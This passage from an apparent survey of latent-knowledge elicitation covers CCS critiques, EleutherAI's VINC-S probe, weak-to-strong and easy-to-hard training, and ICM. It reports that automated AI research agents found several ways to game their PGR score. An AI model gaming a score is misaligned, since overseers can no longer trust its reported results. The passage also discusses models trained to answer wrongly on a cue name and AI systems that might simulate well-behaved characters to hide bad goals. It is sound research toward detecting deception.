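The theorems show that suitable probes exist, not that a linear probe can express them or that CCS will find them. A linear probe cannot follow an arbitrary division of a large set of questions, so restricting CCS to linear probes rules out some of these probes. But activations often have thousands of dimensions, and with that many weights a linear probe can fit almost any division of a few hundred pairs. The experiments also used linear probes, which easily found the planted features.

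Fabien Roger's post *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports signs of overfitting in ordinary use. On questions outside the training data, the CCS loss was sometimes above 0.2, the score a probe would get by giving every text a probability of 0.4. CCS probes were often confident that both texts in a pair were true, or that both were false, though they still tended to pick the right answer. Burns replied that he cared much more about accuracy than about the loss, and that a method without labels could always include the hard questions in its training data.

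The stronger objection to abandonment is that truth, or something close to it, may often be salient anyway. In the random-word experiment on topic classification with Chinchilla, the topic of a text stayed more prominent than "Banana" or "Shed", and PCA and k-means still worked. Roger also found that a single CCS probe trained on many datasets did about as well as separate probes for each, so it must have found something the datasets share rather than a quirk of one prompt.

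He also compared CCS with random, untrained directions. On some of the easier datasets, these averaged 75% accuracy. Part of that accuracy comes from scoring each probe both ways and keeping the better result, but 50% is still the wrong baseline for CCS. Burns thought the result was good news because it suggested that directions with high accuracy are easy to find. He noted that CCS still reached about 95% where random directions reached 75%, which is a fifth as many errors.

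Roger then ran CCS repeatedly, making each new direction orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. With UnifiedQA, excluding the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. He concluded that there are many truth-like features, and that picking out the one that represents a model's beliefs might be hard.

Burns disagreed. If true and false texts form two well-separated groups, many different planes can divide them, and the resulting probes would all give nearly the same answers. In another of Roger's tests, removing the direction between the average true text and the average false text reduced probes to chance accuracy. Burns took this as a sign that the models had, in effect, just one truth-like feature. His reading seems at least as plausible as Roger's. Deciding between them would require questions on which the probes give different answers, and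 easy datasets on which all the probes are highly accurate don't provide them.

The case against CCS is therefore stronger than the case against the whole approach. CCS has no principled advantage over simple clustering, and a user without labels cannot tell when the most salient feature is something other than truth. This rules out using it to detect deception, where a probe that finds the wrong feature may give false reassurance. It matters less to someone who wants better answers on a task and can check the results against some known answers. Farquhar and colleagues add that even this check fails if the probe tracks the beliefs of a simulated character who is right on the known questions and wrong on the rest.

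They also predict that later unsupervised methods will have the same difficulty, even if these use better consistency rules and random words no longer distort their results. This is a conjecture, since their theorems concern only the CCS loss and their experiments cover only CCS, PCA and k-means. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) has since tested newer methods against similar problems.

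The conjecture is based on the idea that a model predicts text better if it represents what other people believe, including political groups, cultures and famous individuals. Each of those sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. Burns had hoped there would be only a few consistent features to choose between. Farquhar and colleagues expect a great many, and doubt that anyone could identify the right one even from a short list.

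The simulated characters would not have to be human, either. A very capable AI system with bad goals might have a detailed model of a well-behaved one. It might also simulate a version of itself that is wrong about the point in question, since working out what would follow if it were wrong is a useful way to reason. Harder tests of knowledge or intelligence would not rule out such characters.

The team tried to demonstrate this but did not succeed. They built a set of statements that implied a political position associated with mistaken beliefs, then looked for CCS probes that had learned those beliefs. They found mostly inaccurate and inconsistent probes. The cause may have been a bug, a model too weak to notice the pattern, or a failure to generalize between datasets, or the hypothesis may have been wrong. Most of the team still thought the hypothesis was around 90–95% likely to be right,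 though one member said 75%.

A commenter on the post questioned whether a base model has any knowledge of its own for a probe to find. Such a model learns to imitate the people who wrote its training text, so the nearest equivalent might be an average of human opinion before the model adjusts it for a particular author. Further training might give a model a more stable point of view. If so, some of these experiments tested for a distinction that Chinchilla did not have, and they are weak evidence about whether later models have it.

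One thing that would change the team's view is evidence that a model stores its own knowledge differently from the knowledge it attributes to others. A talk on the project, *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, suggests looking for this difference by studying the network's internal workings. Farquhar and colleagues thought it moderately plausible that the difference exists, but had spent some time trying to devise a way to search for it, without success.

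## EleutherAI's open project and its probing methods

While critics were showing that CCS tends to find whatever is most salient, a team at EleutherAI was trying to improve it. EleutherAI is a non-profit research group that openly publishes its models and code. In spring 2023 the team set out to build a probe that looks for several properties of truth at once. It also trained a set of models that give wrong answers when given a cue, so that researchers could test whether a probe still finds the right ones. The probe performed little better than simpler ones, but other researchers still use the models.

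### A follow-up to CCS

The project worked on the problem that Christiano and colleagues had posed, starting from CCS. Researchers usually find out what a model has learned by asking it, but EleutherAI considered this potentially dangerous with models that have learned deceptive behaviour.

EleutherAI's write-up of the project, *VINC-S*, notes that CCS results vary a great deal between runs, datasets and models, so a researcher may have to train many probes to get a good one. Without labels, the researcher would also have no sure way to tell which probe was good.

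Much of the work went into software. Laurito, Belrose and colleagues (2025) describe the project's code library in *CCS-Lib*. The library trains an unsupervised probe on each layer of a model and compares it with a supervised one. They thought most existing code demonstrated one paper's methods and was not easy for others to use. The library's 17 authors include Fabien Roger, an early critic of CCS.

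The library has a revised version of CCS that trains faster and uses Platt scaling to determine which end of the direction means "true". Platt scaling fits a multiplier and a constant to labelled examples, and a negative multiplier flips the probe's answers. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky et al. (2023) tried to determine the direction without labels by using the logic of statements joined by "and", much as Burns and colleagues had sketched. They also replicated improvements that Nora Belrose and Alex Mallen of EleutherAI had made to CCS for models that generate text one token at a time, such as GPT-J, on which CCS had done poorly.

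The library's default probe is not CCS, however, but a method called VINC, which the team later extended to VINC-S.

### From one property of truth to several

VINC-S builds on the PCA method, which looks for the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. If A and B are the positions of a pair's "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction, the variance of their difference is

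Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The PCA method resembles CCS because it rewards negative covariance, a form of consistency. The covariance, Cov(A, B), is negative when one text's value tends to be high while the other's is low. But the method also rewards variance regardless of consistency.

VINC-S weights variance and negative covariance separately and adds two terms. One encourages paraphrase invariance, since rewording a statement should not change whether it is true. The researchers write each question in several ways and average the activations across versions before computing the variance and covariance. They then subtract a penalty for how much the versions of a single statement differ along the direction. The team hoped this would help because other classifiers had improved when trained to give the same answer despite changes in an example's surface form.

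The last term is optional and uses labels from trusted examples, if there are any. It rewards directions along which the average true statement lies far from the average false one. With this term alone, VINC-S becomes the difference-in-means probe.

The full score for a direction is

α[Var(A) + Var(B)] − 2γCov(A, B) − βP + δS

where A and B are now averages over paraphrases, P is the variance between paraphrases of the same statement, and S is the variance between the two labelled averages. The researcher chooses the weights α, β, γ and δ, none of which can be negative. The name VINC-S stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision.

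### Solving for the direction

Every term in the score is a quadratic function of the direction. If w is the list of numbers that defines the direction, the whole score can therefore take the form wᵀMw, where M is a symmetric matrix computed from the activations. Doubling w would quadruple this number without changing the direction, so the method considers only vectors of length one. At the best of these, the derivative of

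wᵀMw − λ(wᵀw − 1)

is zero, which gives Mw = λw. A vector that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of M, meaning that multiplying it by M only rescales it, and λ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides by wᵀ shows that the vector's score is λ. The best direction is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, known as the dominant eigenvector.

Standard algorithms can find this vector quickly. CCS training starts from a random direction and may end at a different one on each run, whereas VINC-S should return the same direction every time it is run on the same data. This makes the probe more reliable only in the sense that it always scores best on the formula, and the best-scoring direction may still track something other than truth.

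The vectors w and −w also have the same score. The team used labelled examples to choose between them, so VINC-S needs a few labels even without its supervised term.

### What LEACE removes first

Before fitting the VINC-S probe, the team used LEACE to erase information about which text of the pair an activation came from and which paraphrase the researchers had used. Erasing the first serves the same purpose as normalization in CCS. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that changes activations as little as possible while guaranteeing that no linear classifier can detect a chosen concept in them.

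LEACE removes only concepts that a researcher has specified, so it would not remove a character's opinion unless someone knew to look for it and could label it. Erasing the answer also would not remove a combination like the one that misled CCS in the "Banana" experiment, because the combination has the same average value for both answers.

### A worked example

Suppose a model's activations contain three independent directions, representing truth, the question's topic and a character's opinion. A researcher uses only the variance and covariance terms, each with a weight of one.

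| Direction | Variance on each side | Covariance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | −0.8 | 1 + 1 + 1.6 = 3.6 |
| Topic | 3 | 2.9 | 3 + 3 − 5.8 = 0.2 |
| Character's opinion | 2 | −1.8 | 2 + 2 + 3.6 = 7.6 |

Because the directions are independent, they are the eigenvectors of M, and their scores are the eigenvalues. VINC-S therefore returns the character's opinion.

Topic has the largest variance but the lowest score, because both texts in a pair have the same topic and subtracting one from the other almost eliminates it. Contrast pairs are good at removing features like this. They don't remove the character's opinion, because it changes with the answer, just as truth does. A character who thinks that cats are mammals will also reject the claim that they are not.

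In this example the opinion wins mostly because it has more variance, meaning it is more salient. It is also slightly more consistent than truth, but this matters less, because even if truth were perfectly consistent, with a covariance of −1, its score would rise only to 4. Farquhar and colleagues found this failure in their experiments, and solving the equation exactly does not prevent it.

The paraphrase term wouldn't help if rewording a question affected neither its truth nor the character's opinion, but labels might. Suppose a text's position along the truth direction is one fixed value for true texts and another for false ones, plus unrelated noise. With the numbers in the table, the supervised term adds 0.8δ to the score for truth. If the character's opinion is unrelated to the labels, the score for opinion doesn't change, and truth scores higher once δ is greater than 5. But if the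 character is right about every labelled question, the same calculation adds 1.8δ to the score for opinion, and truth scores lower no matter how much weight the researcher gives to the labels.

### Models that err only for Bob

Mallen and other EleutherAI researchers fine-tuned (further trained) existing language models on new examples to get models that answer wrongly despite knowing the answer. They released 12 datasets and a matching set of "quirky" models, which make systematic errors if the prompt contains the name "Bob" and answer truthfully if it contains "Alice".

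Suppose the model judges sums, and Bob makes the first digit one too high. The model accepts 15 + 53 = 68 when the prompt mentions Alice, but rejects it and accepts 15 + 53 = 78 when the prompt mentions Bob. If the activations still represent 68 as correct in Bob's case, a good probe should detect this.

A probe trained only on Alice's prompts could learn to track either the truth or the answer the model is about to give, since the two agree on those prompts. They differ on Bob's prompts, where a probe that tracks the model's answer will repeat Bob's errors. The two possible probes resemble the direct translator and the human simulator in the 2021 report.

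In the hardest version of the test, researchers train the probe on easy questions with Alice in the prompt, then test it on hard questions with Bob in the prompt. This imitates a situation in which people can label only simple cases and the model gives wrong answers in cases they cannot check.

The best probe was a logistic regression on contrast pairs, an ordinary supervised probe that uses both texts of each pair. It recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training data. If a model's outputs scored 0.90 with Alice and 0.40 with Bob, for example, a probe that recovered 89% of the gap would score about 0.85 with Bob, and one that recovered 75% would score about 0.78.

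So a model can learn to answer wrongly while still representing the right answer in a way a linear probe can detect. The result is much weaker evidence about elicitation without labels, because the probe was trained on correct labels. The test also can't distinguish a probe that detects what the model knows from one that detects what Alice would say, because Alice is always right. Models trained to err on cue may also represent truth differently from models that learn to deceive in other ways.

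The researchers also tried mechanistic anomaly detection. This method learns what a model's internal activity looks like on trusted examples and flags cases where it differs, without working out the right answer. It distinguished untruthful from truthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95. These warnings could be useful even if nobody can recover the truth, since people could decline to rely on the flagged answers. But an anomaly isn't necessarily a falsehood. Every untruthful prompt in this benchmark contains "Bob", which the trusted examples never do, so the score alone does not show whether the detector responded to the untruthfulness or to the unfamiliar name.

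### What the extra terms achieved

The team tested VINC-S with many combinations of weights on the quirky models, training each probe on easy questions with Alice and testing it on hard questions with Bob.

The results depend on the layer. The team first used the earliest informative layer, which is the first layer where a probe achieves 95% of its best improvement over chance on held-out questions of the kind it was trained on. If the best AUROC at any layer were 0.90, this would be the first layer to reach 0.88. At this layer, every combination that included variance worked well, so the choice of other terms made little difference.

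The team then averaged the results over all layers, which separated the methods somewhat more. With a standard frame around the paraphrased questions, the scores were:

| Probe | Terms used | AUROC, Alice easy to Bob hard |
|---|---|---|
| Best VINC-S settings | Variance, without negative covariance | 0.648 |
| Difference-in-means | Supervision only | 0.63 |
| PCA method | Variance and negative covariance equally | 0.611 |

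VINC-S scored only 0.018 more than a difference-in-means probe, which just subtracts one average from another, and 0.037 more than PCA, the unsupervised baseline. These gains are small, especially since the VINC-S figure comes from the best settings in a sweep. All three scores are also fairly close to chance, though averaging over every layer probably makes the probes look worse than they would at a well-chosen layer. The 89% figure measures the share of a gap recovered and comes from a different probe, so these scores don't contradict it.

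The most surprising result was that variance mattered. The researchers had suspected it would be useless because there was no principled reason for truth to have high variance. Negative covariance, which represents the logical rule behind CCS, made results worse when they averaged over all layers, and adding variance partly made up for this. Paraphrase invariance may have helped slightly.

This is some evidence against the original argument for CCS, that logical consistency would distinguish truth from other features. On this benchmark, looking for the most salient feature worked better than looking for the most consistent one. But the researchers trained the probes on prompts where the model was about to give the true answer, so truth was probably salient. The result doesn't show that variance would identify truth if a character's opinion were more salient, as in the worked example.

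Labels also made less difference than one might expect. When the team combined paraphrase invariance with either supervision or variance, supervision did no better than variance and perhaps slightly worse. Some of the best settings left out the supervised term and used labels only to decide which end of the direction meant "true". This is mildly encouraging for unsupervised methods, although the differences are too small to support a strong conclusion.

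The scoring method mattered more than some of these choices. The team always compared the scores of the two texts in a pair and averaged the result over paraphrases, which it found had a large effect. Taking the difference between the two texts was often necessary for good performance, which fits Scott Emmons's argument that contrast pairs are important.

A mismatch between fine-tuning and probing may have affected all the VINC-S results. Fine-tuning trained the quirky models to choose an answer at the last token of the prompt, but the probes read activations at the answer that followed, so those activations were unlike the ones fine-tuning had shaped. This can't make contrast pairs unusable in general, since the most successful probe on the benchmark also used them, but it makes the small differences between VINC-S settings harder to interpret.

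### How the project ended

EleutherAI concluded that the empirical side of the project was "largely unsuccessful", because it had not shown that any method generalized predictably better than the others. It published the method and results anyway for transparency. The write-up almost certainly appeared between February 2024 and October 2025. It uses the 12-task version of the benchmark, which first became public on 6 February 2024, and Laurito and colleagues link to the write-up in their paper of 21 October 2025. Dating it to spring 2023 would wrongly place the results before the criticism by Farquhar and colleagues, which came out in December 2023.

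Burns and other researchers had already found that paraphrase invariance did not help when a strong model learned from a weaker model's labels. The team took this as some evidence against the idea, but still thought it was worth revisiting because the reasons to expect it to work are more likely to hold for more capable models.

EleutherAI released the last packaged version of the library in July 2023, and the code is now in a repository belonging to Cadenza Labs. Several people from the project kept working on related problems. Walter Laurito and Kaarel Hänni helped develop cluster normalization. Mallen and Belrose studied whether a fixed labeling budget is better spent on many cheap labels or a few good ones. EleutherAI's interpretability team later experimented with training strong models on weak labels and reported generally negative results for the variants that used probes.

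The quirky models have remained in use longer than the probe. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which trains a second persona inside a model to report what the model knows, cites them as evidence that probes can recover correct answers when outputs are wrong. *MechELK* (2026) uses them as one of its benchmarks. However, it describes a set of 1,200 factual questions rather than the original 12 datasets, so its scores may not be comparable with EleutherAI's.

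In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model had to infer it. The researchers uncovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal workings. They describe the work as a proof of concept.

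## Training strong models on weak or easy labels

In 2023 Collin Burns, by then at OpenAI, moved from methods that use no labels to methods that use flawed ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a large language model on labels produced by a much smaller one. They hoped the larger model would be more accurate than those labels, an outcome they named weak-to-strong generalization.

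Burns and colleagues never explain why they gave up the rule against labels, but their description of the problem suggests a reason. People may be unable to judge a million lines of code from a superhuman model, but they will usually have some idea of what the code should do, and a method without labels makes no use of it. Burns and colleagues also need less from labels than is usual in training. A model that can write complicated code probably already knows whether the code follows the user's instructions, so the labels only have to bring that knowledge out. Christiano gave similar advice on CCS, which was to use whatever labels are available together with consistency.

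Replacing the human supervisor with a small model also made a new kind of experiment possible. Nobody had a superhuman model to test, but researchers could now study a supervisor less capable than its student and still know the right answers.

### Measuring how much the strong model recovers

The experiment has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels for half of the training examples. This is the weak supervisor.
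2. Have the weak supervisor label the other half, mistakes included.
3. Fine-tune a large base model, the student, on those labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to estimate the best it could do.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72%, and the model trained on correct labels 75%. The student has gained 12 of a possible 15 points, so the PGR is 80%. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would have a PGR of zero.

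PGR can make a method look better than it is because it ignores how well the large model could do without any labels. If zero-shot prompting already gave 73% in this example, training on the weak labels would have made the model worse, but the PGR would still be 80%. Something similar happened with chess puzzles, where students of much weaker supervisors sometimes scored below the same models without fine-tuning. For extracting latent knowledge, the zero-shot comparison matters at least as much as PGR.

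### Rewarding the student for trusting itself

Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the student for reproducing its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues tried to counteract this with an auxiliary confidence loss:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

Here f(x) is the student's probability that the answer to question x is "Yes", and w(x) is the supervisor's. Rounding f(x) to 0 or 1 gives the student's own answer, f̂(x). CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that is lowest when the student's probability matches its target, and α sets the weight on the student's own answer.

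The two terms together are equivalent to training on a single target, (1 − α)w(x) + αf̂(x). Suppose the supervisor gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. Ordinary training would pull the student down towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training makes the student slightly more confident in its disagreement. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.65, which lowers the student's confidence but leaves its answer at "Yes".

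Over the first fifth of training, the researchers raised α from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others, so each student started learning the task from the labels before its own answers had much weight.

The second term closely resembles the confidence term in CCS. Both reward a definite answer, whether or not it is correct. Both can also lead to useless solutions, such as a student that is confident every answer is "Yes". Burns and colleagues prevented this by choosing the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as "Yes". This assumes that the answers are balanced, an assumption that had also helped CCS. Simpler confidence losses gave poor results on very unbalanced data.

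Nothing in CCS indicated which feature to be confident about. Weak labels do, and they also show which answers mean "true". If they are mostly right, the student is unlikely to sort questions by an irrelevant word. The labels give much less protection against the student learning the supervisor's own opinion, which fits them better than the truth does.

### What happened in 2023

The experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. The 22 language datasets covered subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The chess task was to find the best next move, and the reward modelling task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

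| Task | PGR from ordinary fine-tuning | Most helpful change |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | About 25% with the smallest supervisor and largest student; often above 50% for the largest students overall | Confidence loss, which raised 25% to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; up to 40% or more when the models were closer in size | A chain of models, each labelling puzzles for the next larger one |
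| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Training the student to predict the text of the conversations first, which added 10–20 points |

Reward modelling gave the worst results, and it is the task closest to how developers train chatbots, since RLHF relies on a reward model. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further improvements. They could raise the PGR to 30–40% by also stopping training when accuracy peaked, but they needed the correct labels to identify that point.

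None of the changes helped in every setting. The confidence loss helped most when the student was much larger than its supervisor, and could make results worse when they were close in size. The chain of models helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

Burns and colleagues tested paraphrase invariance, which EleutherAI later built into its VINC-S probe. They had the strong model reword each question and penalized it for answering the two versions differently. This brought no improvement on the language datasets they tried, but the test was preliminary and lacked careful tuning, so it doesn't rule the idea out. They still list consistency as a property that the right answers should have, along with being salient to the model and differing from the labels where the labels are wrong.

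Another experiment compared linear probes with fine-tuning on some of the language tasks. A probe trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%, so the final layer did not represent everything the model could do as a simple direction. Fine-tuning the model on weak labels before training the probe on correct ones raised the probe's accuracy to 78%. Learning from partly wrong labels had made the right answers easier to read from the activations. A probe trained without labels might therefore also do better after the model is fine-tuned on weak labels, though the experiment did not test this.

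### Labelling only the easy questions

A supervisor can also avoid mistakes by labelling only easy questions. Easy-to-hard generalization means training on questions that people can label reliably and hoping the model's behaviour carries over to hard ones.

The most encouraging results come from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They measured the supervision gap recovered:

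SGR = (easy − zero-shot) / (hard − zero-shot)

SGR compares a model's accuracy on hard questions without training, after training on easy questions, and after training on hard questions. If zero-shot accuracy is 50%, and training gives 58% with easy questions and 60% with hard ones, the SGR is 8/10, or 80%. SGR uses the strong model's zero-shot accuracy as its baseline, so it avoids the main weakness of PGR.

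For Llama-2 70B, the SGR was usually between 70% and 100% across school science, college-level science and mathematics, trivia, and arithmetic word problems. Ten examples in a prompt were often enough to achieve this. Ten school questions can't teach a model college physics, so Hase and colleagues think the examples bring out knowledge the model already has. They suggest the examples may lead the model to use an internal representation of truth that works at every level of difficulty. To check whether the examples were only showing the model the format, they tried trivially simple questions in the same format. Accuracy still depended on how hard the examples were.

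Easy labels can even be the better choice if hard ones contain more errors. In one test on science questions, training on easy data gave better results on hard questions than training on hard data when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. On college questions, the SGR was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples. The researchers could not rule out that the model had seen the test questions and their answers in its training data, which would make the knowledge easier to bring out.

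Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained an evaluator on labels for easy problems. They reasoned that checking a solution is easier than producing one, so the ability to check might carry over better to harder problems. They used competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty and trained the evaluator on solutions to the three easiest levels, with a mark for each step. The evaluator then scored attempts at harder problems. The researchers used its scores either to choose among many attempts or as the reward in reinforcement learning.

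A model with 7 billion parameters trained this way reached 34.0% over all five levels, against 33.0% for the best earlier result using supervision at every level. A larger model reached 52.5% when the evaluator scored 1,024 attempts per problem. But much of the gain from reinforcement learning was on easy problems. In one set of experiments, accuracy rose from 28.2% to 45.4% on the easy levels but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on the two hard levels. Choosing among attempts was more useful on hard problems. There is therefore better evidence that evaluation carries over to harder problems than that a model trained with the evaluator learns to solve much harder problems.

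OpenAI's 2023 experiments had already given a less favourable result. Models fine-tuned on easy chess puzzles improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than the same models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, make a broader case against easy-to-hard generalization. They used the results of thousands of language models to estimate how hard each question is, divided each of six datasets into ten difficulty levels, and trained models on a single level. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and less on more distant ones, and it sometimes left models below their zero-shot accuracy.

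This doesn't directly contradict Hase and colleagues. Their 70–100% is relative to training on hard questions, which may add little. Their main results are also for a base model, while Kordi and colleagues used models already trained to follow instructions, and further training may have less left to elicit from such models. The training method may matter too. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training Qwen models on easier problems improved their results on harder ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, which Kordi and colleagues used.

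The two groups also mean different things by "hard". Kordi and colleagues found little relation between what people find hard and what models find hard. Human difficulty is the relevant kind for elicitation because it determines which questions people can label. If the two are nearly unrelated, the questions people can label should include many that models find hard, and the training data would be more varied than any one of the ten levels. That is some reason for optimism, but people know the answers to all the questions in these datasets, which include nothing like an unsolved scientific question.

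### What a small model cannot stand in for

A small model's mistakes in weak-to-strong experiments may also not resemble a person's. Burns and colleagues showed that the kind of mistake could greatly change the results. In one test, they trained weak supervisor probes on only some of the numbers in a model's activations and gave the student probe all of them, so the student could reproduce its supervisor exactly. The student hardly improved on its supervisor. When they replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels, because the errors had no pattern to learn.

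A PGR measured with a small model's labels therefore can't predict the PGR with human labels. Human mistakes include widely shared misconceptions, which aren't random. As a check, the researchers suggest having third graders label data for a strong model.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also raises the concern that a future model would imitate its supervisor, which is the human simulator problem. In its experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. This is only limited evidence that a superhuman model would not imitate people, because the students had learned from text written by people and so had little practice at predicting the errors of a small language model. A superhuman model, by contrast, may be very good at predicting what people will say.

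To see what would happen if imitation were easy, the researchers added a sentence to each question stating the supervisor's answer. With ordinary fine-tuning, the average PGR fell from roughly 20% on the original questions to about zero. With the confidence loss, it fell from roughly 80% to about 5%, which was too uncertain to count as a clear improvement over zero. Farquhar and colleagues had used much the same method in their experiment with Alice, where CCS also learned the stated opinion. Training on labels didn't solve the problem in this case, because the labels were the same supervisor answers that had been added to the questions.

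The last difficulty is that the strong model may already have seen people perform the task. Internet text contains many simple science questions with correct answers, so a model trained on it may need little more than a hint to answer similar questions. Consistent with this, the largest models often did about as well with five correct examples in a prompt as after fine-tuning. Knowledge that no person has would not appear in the training text this way, and could be harder to elicit.

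Burns and colleagues answered this partly with an experiment on photographs. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled pictures with 56.6% accuracy. The student was a linear probe on DINO, a vision model that had learned from images without any category labels. It reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, for a PGR of about 42%. So a weak supervisor can bring out an ability that a model never saw demonstrated. But people recognize these categories, and the experiment provides little evidence about concepts that people don't have.

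### Theory, and research by AI agents

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a partial theoretical account of when a student should outperform its supervisor. It finds that the main limits are the weak model's quality and the training objective. The weak model needs to be accurate and well calibrated, and the student should not train too long on the weak model's labels. This agrees with the 2023 experiments, in which students often improved at first and then began to learn the supervisor's mistakes.

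The same paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount they disagree. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement between them is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. This result is appealing because one can measure disagreement without knowing the right answers. Without the assumptions, however, the bound can fail, because a student can also disagree with its teacher by being wrong.

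The largest reported gains since then come from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The student had about 4 billion parameters and the supervisor about half a billion. The task was again to predict which chatbot reply people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23%. The agents reached 97% in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

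One of their methods, with a PGR of 93%, reused CCS. It trains a CCS probe on each layer of the strong model and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The weak labels determine which end of the probe's direction means "true". The method then trains the student mostly on examples where the probe and the weak label agree, assuming that one of them is wrong where they differ. Finally, it makes small random changes to the student's weights and keeps moving in directions that make its answers more confident and more consistent when the two replies are swapped. Because the method combines these steps and also averages 16 separately trained models, its score doesn't show how much the probe contributed.

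The 97% result needs some caution because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and they found several ways to game the score. The researchers therefore tested the agents' ideas on new tasks (Anthropic, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, 2026). The best method had a PGR of 94% on checking mathematics and 47% on checking code, while another reached 75% on mathematics but made the results on code worse. So the gains were not just an artefact of the original scoring, but they depended heavily on the task.

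These results have not yet carried over to a large commercial model. Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 and gained half a percentage point, which was within the noise. The method relies on the base model's own preferences, and they suspect they had not found a good way to extract them. This was a single early attempt, but so far the near-complete recovery has been shown only on one pair of small models.

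### Whether this is a successor to unsupervised search

The research programme continued with weak-to-strong experiments, which Burns and colleagues present as a general way to study both the ELK problem and honesty. The properties they look for in a good answer were also in Burns's 2022 plan.

Weak-to-strong training rewards the model for copying a supervisor, which CCS was distinctive for avoiding. The confidence loss reduces this incentive but does not reliably overcome it, as the test with the supervisor's stated answers showed. The method can fail even when truth is salient, if the supervisor's mistakes are easy to predict.

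The experiments also measure only whether answers on a task improve. A high PGR doesn't show that the method recovered a belief the model was withholding. Burns and colleagues explicitly assume that their base models will not be deceptive, so the experiments don't test whether the method would work on deceptive models.

Research on weak or easy labels has therefore combined supervision with unsupervised methods more than it has replaced them. The labels indicate roughly what the researcher wants, and signals such as confidence and consistency help the model go beyond them. Work without external labels also continued separately. Internal coherence maximization (ICM), published in 2025, uses no weak supervisor and takes its labels from the strong model itself.

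## Fine-tuning a model on labels it finds coherent

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., June 2025) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM). Collin Burns co-authored both this paper and the one that introduced CCS, but the methods differ. ICM uses the model's output probabilities instead of its activations, and it relies mainly on how well the labels predict each other and less on their logical consistency.

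Like weak-to-strong training, ICM assumes that the model already has the concepts it needs, such as "correct" and "helpful", but it tries to elicit them without external labels.

### Scoring a set of labels

ICM turns every task into claims to label True or False. In a mathematics task, each claim is a worked solution to a problem. In a task about chatbot replies, a claim might be "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". ICM then scores a whole set of labels, D, in two ways.

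Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from the others. For each claim xᵢ, the prompt contains all the other claims with their labels, and the model gives a probability to the label yᵢ:

P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so the best possible total is zero. The total is close to zero when the labels follow a pattern that the model recognizes.

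The other part counts contradictions:

I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ)

Here c is 1 if two labels contradict each other and 0 if they don't. The researcher supplies simple rules for what counts as a contradiction. Two solutions to the same problem cannot both be correct if their final answers differ, and "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true.

The overall score is

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

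where α sets the weight on mutual predictability. Wen and colleagues start with α at 50.

They illustrate the score with four statements about harmlessness, for which the labels False, True, False, True do well. A version with invented statements and probabilities shows how this works:

1. Explaining how to break into a house is more harmless than refusing to.
2. Refusing to explain how to break into a house is more harmless than explaining it.
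3. Mocking a grieving user is more harmless than comforting them.
4. Comforting a grieving user is more harmless than mocking them.

| Labels for 1–4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | P | I | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.95 | −0.205 | 0 | −10.3 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −1.427 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.40 | −3.665 | 0 | −183.3 |
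| True, True, True, True | 0.96 | −0.163 | 4 | −12.2 |

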